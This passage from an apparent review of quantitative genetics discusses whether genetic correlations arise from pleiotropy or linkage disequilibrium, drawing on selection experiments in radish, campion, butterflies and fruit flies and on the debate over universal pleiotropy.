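Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

*Predicting long-term response to selection* gives two reasons to be cautious about predictions beyond the first generation. G may change, and natural selection may increasingly counteract the breeder's selection.

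### Radish flowers pulled in opposite directions

In the wild radish population described earlier, the additive genetic variance was 0.65 mm² for filament length and 0.56 mm² for tube length, and their covariance was 0.49 mm². When each family's filament length is plotted against its tube length, the points form a narrow diagonal cloud. Selection for long filaments and short tubes pushes the population along the cloud's short axis.

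The table shows the predicted changes for selection gradients of one unit.

| Selection | Covariance | Change in filament | Change in tube | Change in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer filament, shorter tube | 0.49 | 0.65 − 0.49 = 0.16 | 0.49 − 0.56 = −0.07 | 0.23 |
| Longer filament, shorter tube | 0 | 0.65 | −0.56 | 1.21 |
| Both longer | 0.49 | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.09 |

The covariance slows the traits' separation about fivefold but doesn't stop it. The constraint would be absolute only if the response were zero, which requires a genetic correlation of exactly 1 when the variances are equal.

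Conner and colleagues (2011) tested this prediction. They selected two lines for a large difference between filament and tube length and two for a small or negative one, and let two control lines mate at random. Each line had 12 families per generation. They chose the most extreme plant from every family instead of the most extreme plants overall, which limits the loss of alleles by chance. One set of three lines went through eight generations and the other through nine, with 4,970 plants in total.

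Controls were essential because greenhouse conditions changed. In the original plants, the filaments were on average 0.13 mm longer than the tubes. After eight generations, the average difference was 0.01 mm in one of the low lines and 0.81 mm in the control plants grown beside it, so selection had lowered the difference by 0.80 mm. Comparing the low line with the original plants instead would have given a response of only 0.12 mm.

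The high and low lines ended up 3.4 standard deviations apart in one set and 5.8 in the other. Both traits contributed to the difference. In the second set, filaments were 1.12 mm longer in the high line than in the low line, and tubes were 1.99 mm shorter. Yet the genetic correlation, originally estimated at 0.85, was between 0.81 and 0.91 in all four selected lines. (The variances and covariance above give 0.81 for the original population, slightly below the published estimate.) The average lengths had changed, but within each line, plants with longer filaments still tended to have longer tubes.

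The responses were somewhat smaller than the multivariate equation predicted from the lines' G matrices, but within the 95% confidence regions. Conner and colleagues also calculated the response that their actual selection gradients would have produced without the covariance, and it was again about five times faster.

Separating the two lengths is therefore no evidence that LD had linked them. The researchers consider four explanations, which could all be partly true:

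- Some loci affect only one of the traits. Conner and colleagues think this is the most likely explanation.
- Pleiotropic alleles differ in their relative effects. An allele that lengthens the filament by 0.3 mm and the tube by 0.2 mm increases the difference, so selection for a larger difference would favour it.
- Alleles at other loci modify how the pleiotropic loci affect the relative lengths.
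- Recombination separated some tightly linked loci. The researchers expect this to have contributed little, because nine generations of random mating had not changed the correlation.

Le Rouzic (2022), in *Gene network robustness as a multivariate character*, used selection to separate correlated traits in simulated organisms that reproduced by cloning, and so without recombination. Each organism had a network of six genes that regulated one another. The traits were five measures of how well gene activity withstood disturbances such as random noise and mutations. All five depended on the same network and were substantially correlated, but they could still evolve differently when selection favoured it. New mutations were enough to separate the traits because they did not all change the five measures in the same proportions.

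### How LD would change the response

If LD between loosely linked loci had caused the radish correlation, the traits should have separated faster and faster as the LD decayed. The next table applies the earlier decay formula to the covariance of 0.49, assuming constant variances and no new LD from selection.

| Cause of the covariance | Change in the difference, generation 1 | Generation 3 | Generation 9 |
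|---|---|---|---|
| Pleiotropy | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| LD, c = 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| LD, c = 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| LD, c = 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 1.21 |

The actual response was close to a straight line. This adds little to the case for pleiotropy, because the plants came from a population that had mated at random for seven generations, which would have left less than 1% of any LD between unlinked loci. The comparison would be more useful in a recent cross, where a response that speeds up would be evidence of LD. If c is 0.01, the predicted increase is probably too small to detect.

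### Why replicate lines differ

Two replicate lines can respond similarly to selection on the difference between two traits while the traits themselves change in different ways. Conner, Issaka Salia and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid evolution of a family-diagnostic trait*, selected radishes for a smaller difference between their long and short filaments, whose genetic correlation is 0.91. After five generations, the difference had shrunk by 0.83 mm in one replicate and 1.07 mm in the other, relative to controls. In the first replicate the long filaments became shorter, while in the second the short filaments became longer. The plants with the smallest differences happened to have relatively long short filaments more often in the second replicate, so selection on each length differed between the replicates. The correlation stayed high in both.

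Pleiotropy can also make replicate lines respond differently to identical selection. In *Selection on Copulation Duration in Drosophila melanogaster* (1991), Gromko, Briot and colleagues reported a predictable direct response but unpredictable correlated responses. In 1995, Gromko attributed this kind of unpredictability to an interaction between pleiotropy and the chance sampling of alleles.

Recall the example with a genetic correlation of 0.6, in which four pleiotropic loci push the traits in the same direction and one pushes them in opposite directions. Now select for higher X until the favourable alleles have replaced the others at two of the loci. All five loci affect X equally, so chance decides which two go first:

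| Loci where the favourable allele takes over | Probability | Change in X | Change in Y | Correlation from the remaining loci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two with effects in the same direction | 60% | +2 | +2 | 0.33 |
| One of each kind | 40% | +2 | 0 | 1 |

The direct response is the same in every line, but Y rises in some lines and does not change in others. The average response in Y is 1.2, as a correlation of 0.6 predicts. The lines also end up with very different correlations, even though there is no LD. With hundreds of loci of small effect, these differences would mostly average out.

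White campion may provide a real example. *Rapid reversal of a potentially constraining genetic covariance* describes an attempt to weaken the correlation between flower number and leaf thinness in male plants. The researchers bred equally from families with more flowers than their leaf thinness predicted and families with fewer. Selecting in both directions at once can change the correlation without moving the average of either trait much. After four generations, the genetic correlation had gone from 0.64 to −0.96 in one selected line and 0.47 in the other, compared with 0.52 in the control line.

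The researchers suspect that the cause was founder effects (chance differences among the families that started each line) and changes in the frequency of large-effect alleles. That is plausible, since each line started from only eight families. However, the estimates were imprecise, and the difference between the two selected lines' covariances was only about 1.8 times its standard error. Selection toward both ends can also create new LD, because it favours plants that combine flower-increasing alleles with leaf-thickening ones. The experiment did not end with a period of random mating, which could have shown whether the negative correlation would last.

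In *Elimination of a genetic correlation between the sexes via artificial correlational selection*, Delph, Steven and colleagues (2011) had used a similar method on the correlation in flower size between males and females of the same species. Brothers of females with large flowers also tend to have large flowers. Each plant has only one sex, so they had to select whole families by the average flower size of their sons and daughters. According to Oxford University Press' *Breaking Genetic Correlations*, they used three selected lines and three control lines.

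The correlation fell sharply in two of the three selected lines in fewer than five generations, and in one of them it was close to zero. Delph and colleagues then selected for smaller flowers in females only. Males changed significantly less in this line than in a control line whose correlation was still close to 1, which confirmed that the correlation had fallen.

Pleiotropy is the natural explanation for the original correlation, since males and females share most of their genes and an allele for large flowers can act in both. Loosely linked loci in LD are a poor alternative, because recombination should have weakened the correlation in the control lines too. The correlation's near disappearance under selection doesn't count against pleiotropy, because selection may have favoured alleles that affect the two sexes differently. *Silene, a versatile model system* reports that traits that differ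 between the sexes in white campion typically involve at least one locus of large effect inherited with the sex-determining region. A few such loci could change a correlation quickly, though this doesn't show that they did so here.

### Butterfly eyespots

*Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters* (Allen, Beldade and colleagues, 2008) compares two genetic correlations in the butterfly *Bicyclus anynana*. Its wings have several eyespots, each with a black ring inside a gold one. The genetic correlation between two eyespots was 0.58 for size and 0.68 for colour (how much of the spot was black). For each trait, the researchers selected some lines to change both eyespots in the same direction and others to change them in opposite directions. Both experiments covered ten generations. Beldade's group had first reported the size experiment in 2002.

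Selection easily produced butterflies with one large eyespot and one small one. The sizes changed about as fast in opposite directions as in the same direction. But ten generations of selection produced no new combinations of a black eyespot with a gold one, although both spots rapidly changed colour together.

The similar genetic correlations make this contrast look more surprising than it is. Allen and colleagues measured the response per unit of selection differential, the gap between the chosen parents and the population average. This rate also depends on the phenotypic correlation, which was 0.52 for size and 0.42 for colour. If both eyespots have equal variances and heritabilities, the expected ratio of the rates for opposite and same-direction selection is:

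[(1 − r(A)) / (1 + r(A))] × [(1 + r(P)) / (1 − r(P))]

This gives expected ratios of 0.84 for size and 0.47 for colour. The measured rates give average ratios of about 0.95 and 0.17, so size responded roughly as expected and colour responded less than expected. But the estimated genetic correlation of 0.68 has a standard error of 0.15, and a true value of 0.87 would be enough to explain the colour result.

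Allen and colleagues attribute the contrast to how eyespots develop. Cells at the centre of each eyespot release a chemical signal whose strength largely determines the spot's size. The strength of each signal can change separately. Colour depends on how sensitive the surrounding tissue is to the signal, and this sensitivity seems similar across large parts of the wing.

The researchers supported this idea by piercing pupal wings where no eyespot normally forms, which causes one to develop there. These artificial eyespots were blacker in lines selected for black eyespots than in lines selected for gold ones, so selection had also changed tissue in a part of the wing that the researchers had not targeted. This is stronger evidence of a shared cause than the failed selection alone, because selection could also have failed if the starting population lacked suitable alleles.

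Allen and colleagues also suggest that the breakdown of LD from past natural selection may have helped the eyespot sizes separate. This seems unlikely for loosely linked loci, because the butterflies came from a large laboratory population that had bred for more than 100 generations. LD between tightly linked loci could have lasted that long, but it would have broken down too slowly to help much in ten generations.

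### When selection stops

If LD between loosely linked loci has altered a correlation, the change should fade once mating becomes random. Norwegian SciTech News' *Searching for answers to a century old biological question* (2015) describes an experiment led by Geir Bolstad in which a change did disappear, although LD was probably not the main reason. In fruit flies, one wing vein is consistently about 11% longer when the wing is 10% larger.

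Bolstad's team selected some populations for a steeper relationship between wing size and vein length, and others for a flatter one. After 26 generations, a 10% larger wing in females came with a 14% longer vein in the steeper populations and an 8% longer vein in the flatter ones. These values lie at the edge of the range among 111 related species. After selection stopped, the relationship returned to normal within 15 generations.

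Selection could have changed the slope by creating LD between alleles for large wings and alleles for long veins, because the slope is the covariance between vein length and wing size divided by the variance in wing size (both on a logarithmic scale). The team had tried to prevent this by mating large flies with small ones. At the average recombination fraction in these flies, 0.365, about 90% of such LD would disappear in five generations, so if LD had contributed, the slope should have returned quickly at first and then levelled off. The team estimated that LD could account for at most 20% of the change in males and 14% in females, but the standard errors were over 20 percentage points, so a substantial contribution is still possible.

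In the same experiment, the researchers selected other populations for longer or shorter veins at a given wing size, which changed the average length by 6% to 9% in seven generations. This change hardly faded over the next 16 generations, so natural selection on wing shape itself was probably weak in the laboratory. The researchers favor pleiotropy as the explanation for the slope's return. They suggest that the alleles that changed the slope also had harmful effects elsewhere in the body, so natural selection removed them.

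Two studies from 2026 also support the idea that pleiotropy helps limit the evolution of fly wings. *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* (Cai, 2026) shows that selection on wing size alone could limit the evolution of other wing traits affected by the same mutations. *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, described in the previous section, attributes the limits to the mutations' side effects outside the wing. But it reports selection against unusual wing shapes in general, which is hard to reconcile with the stable vein lengths in Bolstad's experiment.

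### Telling the causes apart

LD between loosely linked loci predicts different patterns from pleiotropy:

| Observation | LD between loosely linked loci | Pleiotropy or very tight linkage |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected control lines | The correlation fades | The correlation persists, apart from chance changes |
| Selection at right angles to the correlation | The traits separate faster over time | The traits separate at a steady rate until useful alleles run out |
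| Correlation in replicate selected lines | It fades in all of them | It may persist or change differently in each, especially with few loci |
| After selection stops | Changes in the correlation due to new LD fade quickly, then level off | Changes due to allele frequencies last unless natural selection opposes them |

Tracking the trait averages after selection stops also helps. If effects are additive, the average of a trait is Σ 2pᵢaᵢ plus a constant. D does not appear, so the breakdown of LD can change a correlation but not an average. If the averages also return to their earlier values, allele frequencies must have changed, most likely through natural selection.

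The patterns are clearest in large lines, where chance matters less. None of them distinguishes pleiotropy from very tight linkage. To do that, researchers have to map the genes that responded to selection.

Nuzhdin, Dilda and Mackay (1999), in *The genetic architecture of selection response*, started with fruit fly lines selected for many or few bristles on the abdomen or on the side of the thorax. They crossed chromosomes from these lines into an unselected inbred strain, bred recombinants over several generations, and mapped the loci behind the direct and correlated responses to selection. Dudycha and colleagues cite the results as evidence that linkage was a more likely cause than pleiotropy.

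But selection itself could have created some of that LD. When an allele spreads quickly through a small line, neighbouring alleles on the same chromosome spread with it. If one of them affects the other set of bristles, both counts will change, even if the two alleles were not associated in the original population. The mapping can therefore show why the second trait changed in the selected lines, but the original correlation may have had a different cause.

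## The dispute over universal pleiotropy

The tests described so far are meant to show whether a genetic change affects two particular traits. Some geneticists think that every mutation affects every trait, if only slightly, a thesis known as universal pleiotropy. Others point to experiments in which a typical gene affects only a handful of the traits measured. If universal pleiotropy holds, finding that a locus affects two traits does little to explain why those traits are correlated and others are not.

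### Why side effects make a mutation less useful

Ronald Fisher's geometric model, published in 1930, represents an organism as a point in a space with one axis for each trait. Another point, the optimum, marks the best combination of trait values, and fitness falls with distance from it. A mutation moves the organism in a random direction and is beneficial if it brings the organism closer to the optimum.

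Suppose one trait is ten units from its best value and all the others are at theirs, so the squared distance to the optimum is 100. A mutation that moves the first trait one unit closer reduces this to 81, but each other trait it shifts by one unit adds 1. The mutation still helps if it has 18 such side effects, which bring the squared distance to 99, but does harm if it has 20, which bring it to 101.

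More generally, let z be the distance to the optimum, r the length of the mutation's step, and θ the angle between the step and the direction of the optimum. The new squared distance is z² + r² − 2zr cos θ, so the mutation is beneficial if cos θ is greater than r/2z. With n traits, cos θ averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√n, because most directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to any given one. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then for large n:

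P(beneficial) ≈ 1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)

For a step one-fifth as long as the distance to the optimum, this probability is 50% with one trait, 31% with 25, 16% with 100 and 2% with 400.

In 2000, Allen Orr used the model to calculate how fast a population adapts, and found that the rate drops steeply as the number of traits rises. Biologists call this the cost of complexity. As Jianzhi Zhang explains, Orr assumed that every mutation affects every trait, so the number of traits, n, stood for both the organism's complexity and the pleiotropy of its mutations. If mutations affect only a small share of traits, complexity slows adaptation less.

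Biologists usually credit universal pleiotropy to Fisher and Sewall Wright, but Paaby and Rockman argue that neither held the literal version, in which every gene affects every character. Wright's "principle of universal pleiotropy" was that a gene replacement generally affects many characters, and he elsewhere qualified it with words like "nearly" and "almost". The axes in Fisher's model are independent components of fitness, which need not correspond to anything a biologist would measure. Estimates of their number in worms, flies and cows are about two. The clearest literal statement came from Kacser and Burns in 1981. They reasoned that all of a cell's enzymes belong to one network, so in principle "variation anywhere in the genome affects every character".

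Paaby and Rockman call this literal version the strong hypothesis of universal pleiotropy. Under their weak hypothesis, a mutation can affect any trait and usually affects several, but it may have no effect on others.

### Counting the traits that a gene affects

For a long time there was little evidence either way. In 2008, Günter Wagner and colleagues used a cross between mice selected for large and small bodies to map QTL for 70 skeletal traits. By Zhang's count there were 120 QTL, and the median one affected six traits. (Paaby and Rockman give 102 QTL, with an average of 7.8 traits and a maximum of 30.)

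A QTL can contain several genes, so Wang, Liao and Zhang (2010) analyzed data on genes that researchers had disabled one at a time, and a database of known gene functions in yeast. The table combines their results with those for the mouse QTL and from a similar study of stickleback fish, using the numbers in Zhang's review.

| Genetic differences | Traits examined | Median number affected |
|---|---|---|
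| Mouse QTL | 70 skeletal traits | 6 |
| Stickleback QTL | 54 measures of body shape | 1 |
| Yeast gene deletions | 279 features of cell shape | 7 |
| Yeast gene deletions | Growth in 22 environments | 2 |
| Yeast genes in a database | 120 physiological functions | 1 |
| Silenced worm genes | 44 features of the early embryo | 4 |
| Mouse gene knockouts | 308 traits of body and physiology | 6 |

In each case the distribution is roughly L-shaped, with many genes or QTL affecting a few traits and a few affecting many. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, a 2012 review by William Hill, gives a mean of 21.6 traits for yeast cell shape, three times the median.

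Wang and colleagues also found that the effects were modular, meaning that genes tended to affect traits within the same group. They linked each gene to the traits it affected, then compared the resulting networks with versions in which they had shuffled the links but kept the number of links for each gene and each trait. The real networks were more modular than the shuffled ones by dozens of standard deviations. Modularity also reduces the cost of complexity, because a mutation can improve the jaw without disturbing the liver.

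### Do more pleiotropic mutations have larger effects?

The cost of complexity also depends on the size of the effects. Let T be the total size of a mutation's effects (the length of its step in Fisher's space) and n the number of traits it affects. Wagner and colleagues, and later Wang and colleagues, described the relationship as:

T = a·nᵇ

Orr assumed that b is zero, so a mutation that affects more traits changes each of them less. If a mutation's effect on each trait doesn't depend on how many traits it affects, b is 0.5. The estimates are higher than that, at 0.60 for yeast cell shape and 0.72 for a set of traits in the plant *Arabidopsis*. In the mouse cross, too, QTL that affected more traits had larger effects on each.

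The rate of adaptation falls with n if b is below 0.5 and rises if b is above it. Only part of a mutation's step leads toward the optimum, typically T/√n. For small steps, both the chance that a beneficial mutation spreads and the fitness it adds are proportional to this part, so the rate is proportional to T²/n, or n to the power 2b − 1. But when T becomes large, mutations overshoot or cause too many side effects, and the rate falls again.

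The next table gives rates calculated from Fisher's model, relative to the rate for a mutation that affects one trait and moves it 2% of the way to the optimum.

| Traits affected | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

When b is 0.6, adaptation is fastest at an intermediate level of pleiotropy. Zhang reports some support for this from *Arabidopsis*, where the signs of positive selection were strongest for variants with intermediate pleiotropy. A moderate amount of pleiotropy may therefore help adaptation, if the estimates of b are right.

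### What the counts leave out

Researchers count a gene as affecting a trait only if the effect is statistically significant. Suppose a mutation affects 20 traits and an experiment has a 25% chance of detecting each effect. The experiment will detect five effects on average and, if the detections are independent, between two and eight about 93% of the time. The chance of detecting all 20 is about one in a trillion. A second experiment with the same power would also detect about five, but on average the two experiments would have only 1.25 detected effects in common. Anyone who treated non-significant effects as zero would conclude that the mutation affects few traits, and perhaps that its effects differ between laboratories.

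We can't correct the count of detected traits by dividing it by the experiment's statistical power, because the power depends on the sizes of the effects, which are unknown. Five detected traits could come from five large effects that the experiment always detects, or from 100 small ones that each have a 5% chance of being detected.

In *On the pleiotropic structure of the genotype-phenotype map* (2012), Hill and Xu-Sheng Zhang (not the Zhang of the gene-deletion study) modelled loci that all affected every trait, but by varying amounts. They found that such models could give results similar to the experimental ones, including apparent modularity.

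A simple calculation shows how. Let every mutation affect all 250 traits in an experiment, with true effects that follow a normal distribution around zero. An effect counts as significant if its estimate is more than three standard errors from zero. Mutations differ only in their overall strength:

| Standard deviation of the true effects (in standard errors) | Traits affected | Average number of significant traits | Approximate total size of significant effects (in standard errors) |
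|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 250 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 250 | 44.9 | 27.7 |

If weak mutations are much more common than strong ones, the distribution of counts will be L-shaped even when pleiotropy is universal. The total size also rises as the count to the power of about 0.56, so the significance threshold alone can produce a value of b above 0.5. The yeast estimate of 0.60 could still be correct, but it is weak evidence about how real effects scale.

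Wang and colleagues' own data fit this picture in one respect. For most yeast deletions, the effects on cell shape were roughly normally distributed around zero, and deletions with a wider distribution had a larger number of significant effects. Zhang suggests that this width could be used to measure pleiotropy, since it should depend less on measurement sensitivity than the number of significant effects does.

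Paaby and Rockman also object to how the studies chose genes and traits. The yeast data left out 1,105 genes whose deletion is lethal, nearly a fifth of all the genes. A dead cell differs from a living one in every trait, so including these genes makes the distribution U-shaped, with a second peak at the maximum. In the growth experiment, a deletion counted as having an effect in an environment only if it changed growth there relative to normal conditions, so a mutant that grew slowly everywhere scored zero. The 661 worm genes in the embryo data were all essential, so any adult trait added to the list would have counted as affected by every gene.

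The objection about lethal genes is correct about what happens when a gene is missing. It is less relevant to evolution or breeding, which depend on mutations that organisms survive. A milder mutation in an essential gene might affect many traits or only one, and the deletion data cannot show which.

The choice of traits is a harder problem. A mutation that lengthens and widens a leaf in proportion affects two traits if biologists record length and width, but only one if they record size and shape. Zhang acknowledges that no objective rule determines when two correlated traits are really one, and that in practice researchers count them separately unless the correlation is perfect. Measuring a bone in ten places instead of two can therefore raise the number of traits counted for every gene that affects the bone. It can also make the network look more modular, because the ten measurements will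 tend to change together.

Researchers can also count the same data differently. Wang and colleagues found an average of 4.6 defects per worm gene and considered this low. According to Paaby and Rockman, *Systematic Analysis of Pleiotropy in C. elegans Early Embryogenesis* had earlier found an average of seven in the same screen and considered pleiotropy extensive. The earlier paper also points out that one early defect can cause many later ones, so some of this pleiotropy may be vertical.

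Linked loci within a QTL make some counts too high. Paaby and Rockman think this bias is tiny compared with the effects that studies miss, because most QTL studies leave the majority of the heritable variation unexplained.

Other evidence suggests the counts are too low. Hill's review lists the share of fruit fly mutations, each caused by an inserted piece of DNA, that affected each of seven traits in Trudy Mackay's experiments: 41% for starvation resistance, 37% for startle response, 35% for aggression, 22% to 23% each for wing shape and two sets of bristles, and 5.6% for response to smells. If these percentages apply to the same set of mutations, the average mutation affected 1.9 of the seven traits. Paaby and Rockman make a similar argument from mutation-accumulation experiments, which suggest that about a tenth of new mutations affect any given trait. With 100 traits, the average mutation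 would affect about ten.

### Can a mutation have no effect at all?

Wagner and Jianzhi Zhang replied to Hill and Xu-Sheng Zhang in 2012 that universal pleiotropy is not a valid null hypothesis, because no result could refute it. Whenever an experiment finds no effect, a supporter can say that the effect was too small to detect. Wagner and Jianzhi Zhang argued that researchers should instead assume that a gene has no effect on a trait, and abandon that assumption only if the data require it. In the 2023 review, Jianzhi Zhang adds that if every mutation affects every trait, saying that a particular gene affects a particular trait becomes meaningless. In an extreme case, changing one DNA letter slightly alters a cell's supply of the four letters, which could have minute effects on everything else.

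They are right that the strong hypothesis can't be tested, and Paaby and Rockman agree. But an experiment can't establish that an effect is exactly zero either, only that it is probably smaller than some limit. If the estimate is zero with a standard error of 0.01 units, effects larger than about 0.02 units are unlikely, but an effect of 0.001 units is still quite possible. Treating zero as the null hypothesis is a convention for deciding when to report an effect, not a reason to believe that unreported effects are absent.

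Natural selection can act on effects far smaller than any laboratory could detect, so an effect too small to measure may still matter. Zhang puts the smallest change in a trait that selection can act on at 1/(kNₑ), where Nₑ is the effective population size and k is the trait's importance to fitness. If k is 0.1 and Nₑ is a million, the smallest relevant change is 0.001%. If individuals typically differ by 10% in the trait, detecting such a change at three standard errors would require nearly two billion mutants and as many controls. Conversely, a change of 1% in an unimportant trait can be easy to measure but make no difference to evolution.

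*Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics*, a 2016 review, therefore describes the dispute as one about whether small effects are biologically significant. The answer depends on the purpose. An effect of 0.001% could determine an allele's fate over thousands of generations, but a plant breeder could safely ignore it.

Estimating the distribution of effect sizes is more useful than counting the traits a mutation affects. Paaby and Rockman suggest comparing a general model, in which any mutation can affect any trait, with some effects possibly zero, against a modular model, in which effects mostly stay within groups of traits. The modular model is a special case of the general one, so researchers can compare them with a likelihood-ratio test. The test could show that effects are much larger within modules than between them, but researchers would have great difficulty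 using it to tell whether effects between modules are zero or just very small.

### The omnigenic model

Human genome-wide association studies (GWAS) revived the idea that nearly every gene affects every trait. In *An Expanded View of Complex Traits*, Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) proposed the omnigenic model to explain why GWAS find weak effects all over the genome, often near genes with no obvious connection to the trait. In this model, core genes affect a disease directly, while peripheral genes affect it by slightly changing the activity of core genes. Because genes regulate one another through dense networks, nearly every gene active in the relevant tissue is peripheral. Each peripheral gene has a tiny effect, but there are so many that together they account for most of the heritability.

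Boyle and colleagues estimated that 62% of common SNPs are associated with height. Most of these associations come from LD with causal variants, but Boyle and colleagues still estimated that there are more than 100,000 causal variants.

If most genes affect each trait, many genes must affect more than one trait. For example, if 60% of genes affect height and 60% affect blood pressure, at least 20% must affect both. But the omnigenic model does not imply universal pleiotropy, because a gene that is active only in the retina need not affect height.

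Wray and colleagues (2018) criticized the model in *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model*. They accept that very many variants contribute to common diseases, but they doubt that each disease has a small set of core genes and think the search for such genes should not guide research. Their criticism matters for drug development, but it does not weaken the case for widespread pleiotropy.

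Simons, Bullaughey and colleagues (2017), in *A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits*, applied Fisher's geometric model to GWAS data. They assumed that selection favours intermediate values of n traits, so the strength of selection against an allele is proportional to the sum of its squared effects on those traits. Among alleles under equally strong selection, the effects on any one trait then follow a distribution whose shape depends on n. Their predictions fitted the results for height and body mass index well. But the distribution is already close to normal at ten traits and hardly changes beyond that, so this approach is much better at distinguishing one trait from ten than ten from a thousand.

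### Which side effects matter in a given environment

Another approach avoids having to choose a list of traits. In *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy* (2020), Kinsler, Geiler-Samerotte and Petrov studied 292 yeast mutants that had adapted to a low-glucose medium. Each mutant carried a DNA barcode, so the researchers could grow them all together with their ancestor and calculate their fitness from changes in the barcodes' frequencies. They did this in 25 environments nearly identical to the one in which the mutants had evolved and 20 that were quite different, for example with added salt or a longer wait for fresh food.

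The researchers assumed that the fitness of mutant i in environment j is a sum over hidden traits:

f(i, j) = p(i, 1)e(1, j) + p(i, 2)e(2, j) + …

Here p(i, 1) is mutant i's effect on the first hidden trait, and e(1, j) is how much that trait matters in environment j. They then looked for the number of hidden traits needed to explain everything but the noise in the data from the 25 similar environments.

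A mutation that helps in one environment and harms in another isn't necessarily pleiotropic, because a single trait can be useful in one and harmful in the other. Mutants with similar fitness in the original environment but different fitness elsewhere are better evidence of pleiotropy. Mutations in *GPB2* and *PDE2*, two genes that restrain the same signalling pathway, had similar benefits in the original environment. In very salty medium, the *PDE2* mutants did extremely badly, while the *GPB2* mutants were not particularly sensitive. If both mutations had changed only the same hidden trait, the model would have predicted similar fitness in salt too.

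Eight hidden traits were enough to explain fitness in the similar environments, and the first explained 95% of the variation. The three smallest contributed about 1% there, but mattered much more in some distant environments. When the yeast had to wait six days for fresh food instead of two, a model with the five largest traits explained 25% of the variation in fitness among mutants it had not been fitted to, and a model with all eight explained 46%.

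Kinsler and colleagues call the mutations "locally modular" and "globally pleiotropic". This pattern helps explain how mutations with many side effects can still be beneficial, since most of those effects hardly change fitness where the mutations evolved. The number eight depends on the precision of the measurements, so it does not estimate how many traits a mutation affects. The researchers expect the true number of relevant traits to be much larger.

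The mutants might have looked simple in the environment where they evolved only because selection had picked out those without harmful side effects there. If so, explaining the same mutants' fitness in a new environment should take more hidden traits. Ghosh, Kinsler and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Low-dimensional genotype-fitness mapping across divergent environments suggests a limiting functions model*. They chose three base environments (fresh food every two days, fresh food every day, and added salt) and made about 20 small changes to each, such as a slightly different temperature.

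For mutants that had evolved with food every two days, four hidden traits were detectable above the noise in that environment and three in each of the other two. Other groups of mutants also showed no consistent increase in the number of hidden traits outside the environment they had evolved in. The hidden traits overlapped only partly across environments. For instance, one that explained little of the variation with daily feeding explained nearly 20% in salt.

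Ghosh and colleagues compare this to a limiting nutrient. A cell needs many nutrients, but the scarcest one sets its growth rate. Likewise, a cell has to perform many functions, but only a few limit its fitness at any time, and a mutation's effects on the others remain hidden until the environment changes. A mutation could therefore affect a great many traits while only three or four matter to selection. The evidence is limited to laboratory yeast in glucose medium. Most of the mutations either doubled the whole genome or changed signalling pathways, which are known to be especially pleiotropic, so random mutations might behave differently.

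Other yeast experiments also found that adapting to one environment often changes fitness in others. Bakerlee, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics and variability in the pleiotropic effects of adaptation*, let populations adapt to one of three environments for 1,000 generations. Most populations also became fitter in the other environments, though many did worse at 21 °C. Each population had accumulated many mutations, so the changes in fitness can't be assigned to single mutations. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of haploid and diploid populations*, sequenced adapted lineages to identify the mutations likely to be responsible, and found that most lineages had altered fitness in at least one environment where they had not evolved. Mutations in the same gene tended to have similar effects. But Chen and colleagues count any change in fitness in another environment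 as pleiotropy, so a mutation that alters only one trait would count if that trait affects fitness in several environments.

### Where the two sides stand

Recent studies have not settled the dispute. Zhang's 2023 review still concludes that most genes have low pleiotropy, but acknowledges that limited statistical power could make the counts too low. *Barcoded bulk QTL mapping reveals highly polygenic and epistatic architecture*, a large 2022 study of yeast, identified 449 genes that appeared to affect growth in more than one of 18 environments. *Natural variation in Drosophila shows weak pleiotropic effects*, published the same year, reported weak effects, which are compatible with both views because supporters of universal pleiotropy expect most effects to be weak. Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex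 and Mendelian Traits*, compared patterns of pleiotropy between humans and mice, and between single-gene diseases and traits that depend on many genes. They still describe the prevalence of pleiotropy as a matter of debate.

Whether pleiotropy hinders adaptation is also in question. *Identifying the Degree of Gene Reuse During Repeated Adaptation* (2025) explains that, on Fisher's and Orr's reasoning, populations facing the same challenge should tend to reuse genes with low pleiotropy, because mutations in those genes do less harm to other traits. But *Pleiotropy increases parallel selection signatures during adaptation from standing genetic variation* (2025) reports that populations responded more similarly at more pleiotropic genes, possibly because they adapted from existing alleles, whereas the theory concerns new mutations. Earlier selection would already have removed the alleles with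 the worst side effects.

### How much of a correlation does pleiotropy explain?

If pleiotropy is universal or close to it, a test that only detects whether a variant affects two traits will, given enough data, be positive for all or nearly all variants. The share of variants that pass would then depend mainly on the size of the study.

Traits can be uncorrelated even if pleiotropy is universal. Suppose 1,000 loci affect both of two traits, with effects of equal size, and each locus is equally likely to push the traits in the same direction or in opposite directions. Without LD, the genetic correlation will typically be within about 0.03 of zero. With only ten such loci, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.3 in either direction. Paaby and Rockman note that in evolution, too, the effects of many small pleiotropic loci can cancel out, while a few large ones usually create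 strong correlations. A genetic correlation of 0.6 between traits with thousands of shared loci therefore suggests either that the effects tend to point in the same direction or that LD connects alleles with different effects.

Both causes can operate at the same loci. Return to the example of two loci with allele frequencies of 0.5 and a D of 0.15, but let each locus also have a small effect on the other trait. Locus A adds 1 unit to trait 1 and 0.05 units to trait 2, and locus B does the reverse. By the covariance formula from the first section, pleiotropy contributes 0.05 to the genetic covariance and LD contributes 0.30:

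| | Covariance from pleiotropy | Covariance from LD | Genetic correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before random mating | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| After LD has disappeared | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |

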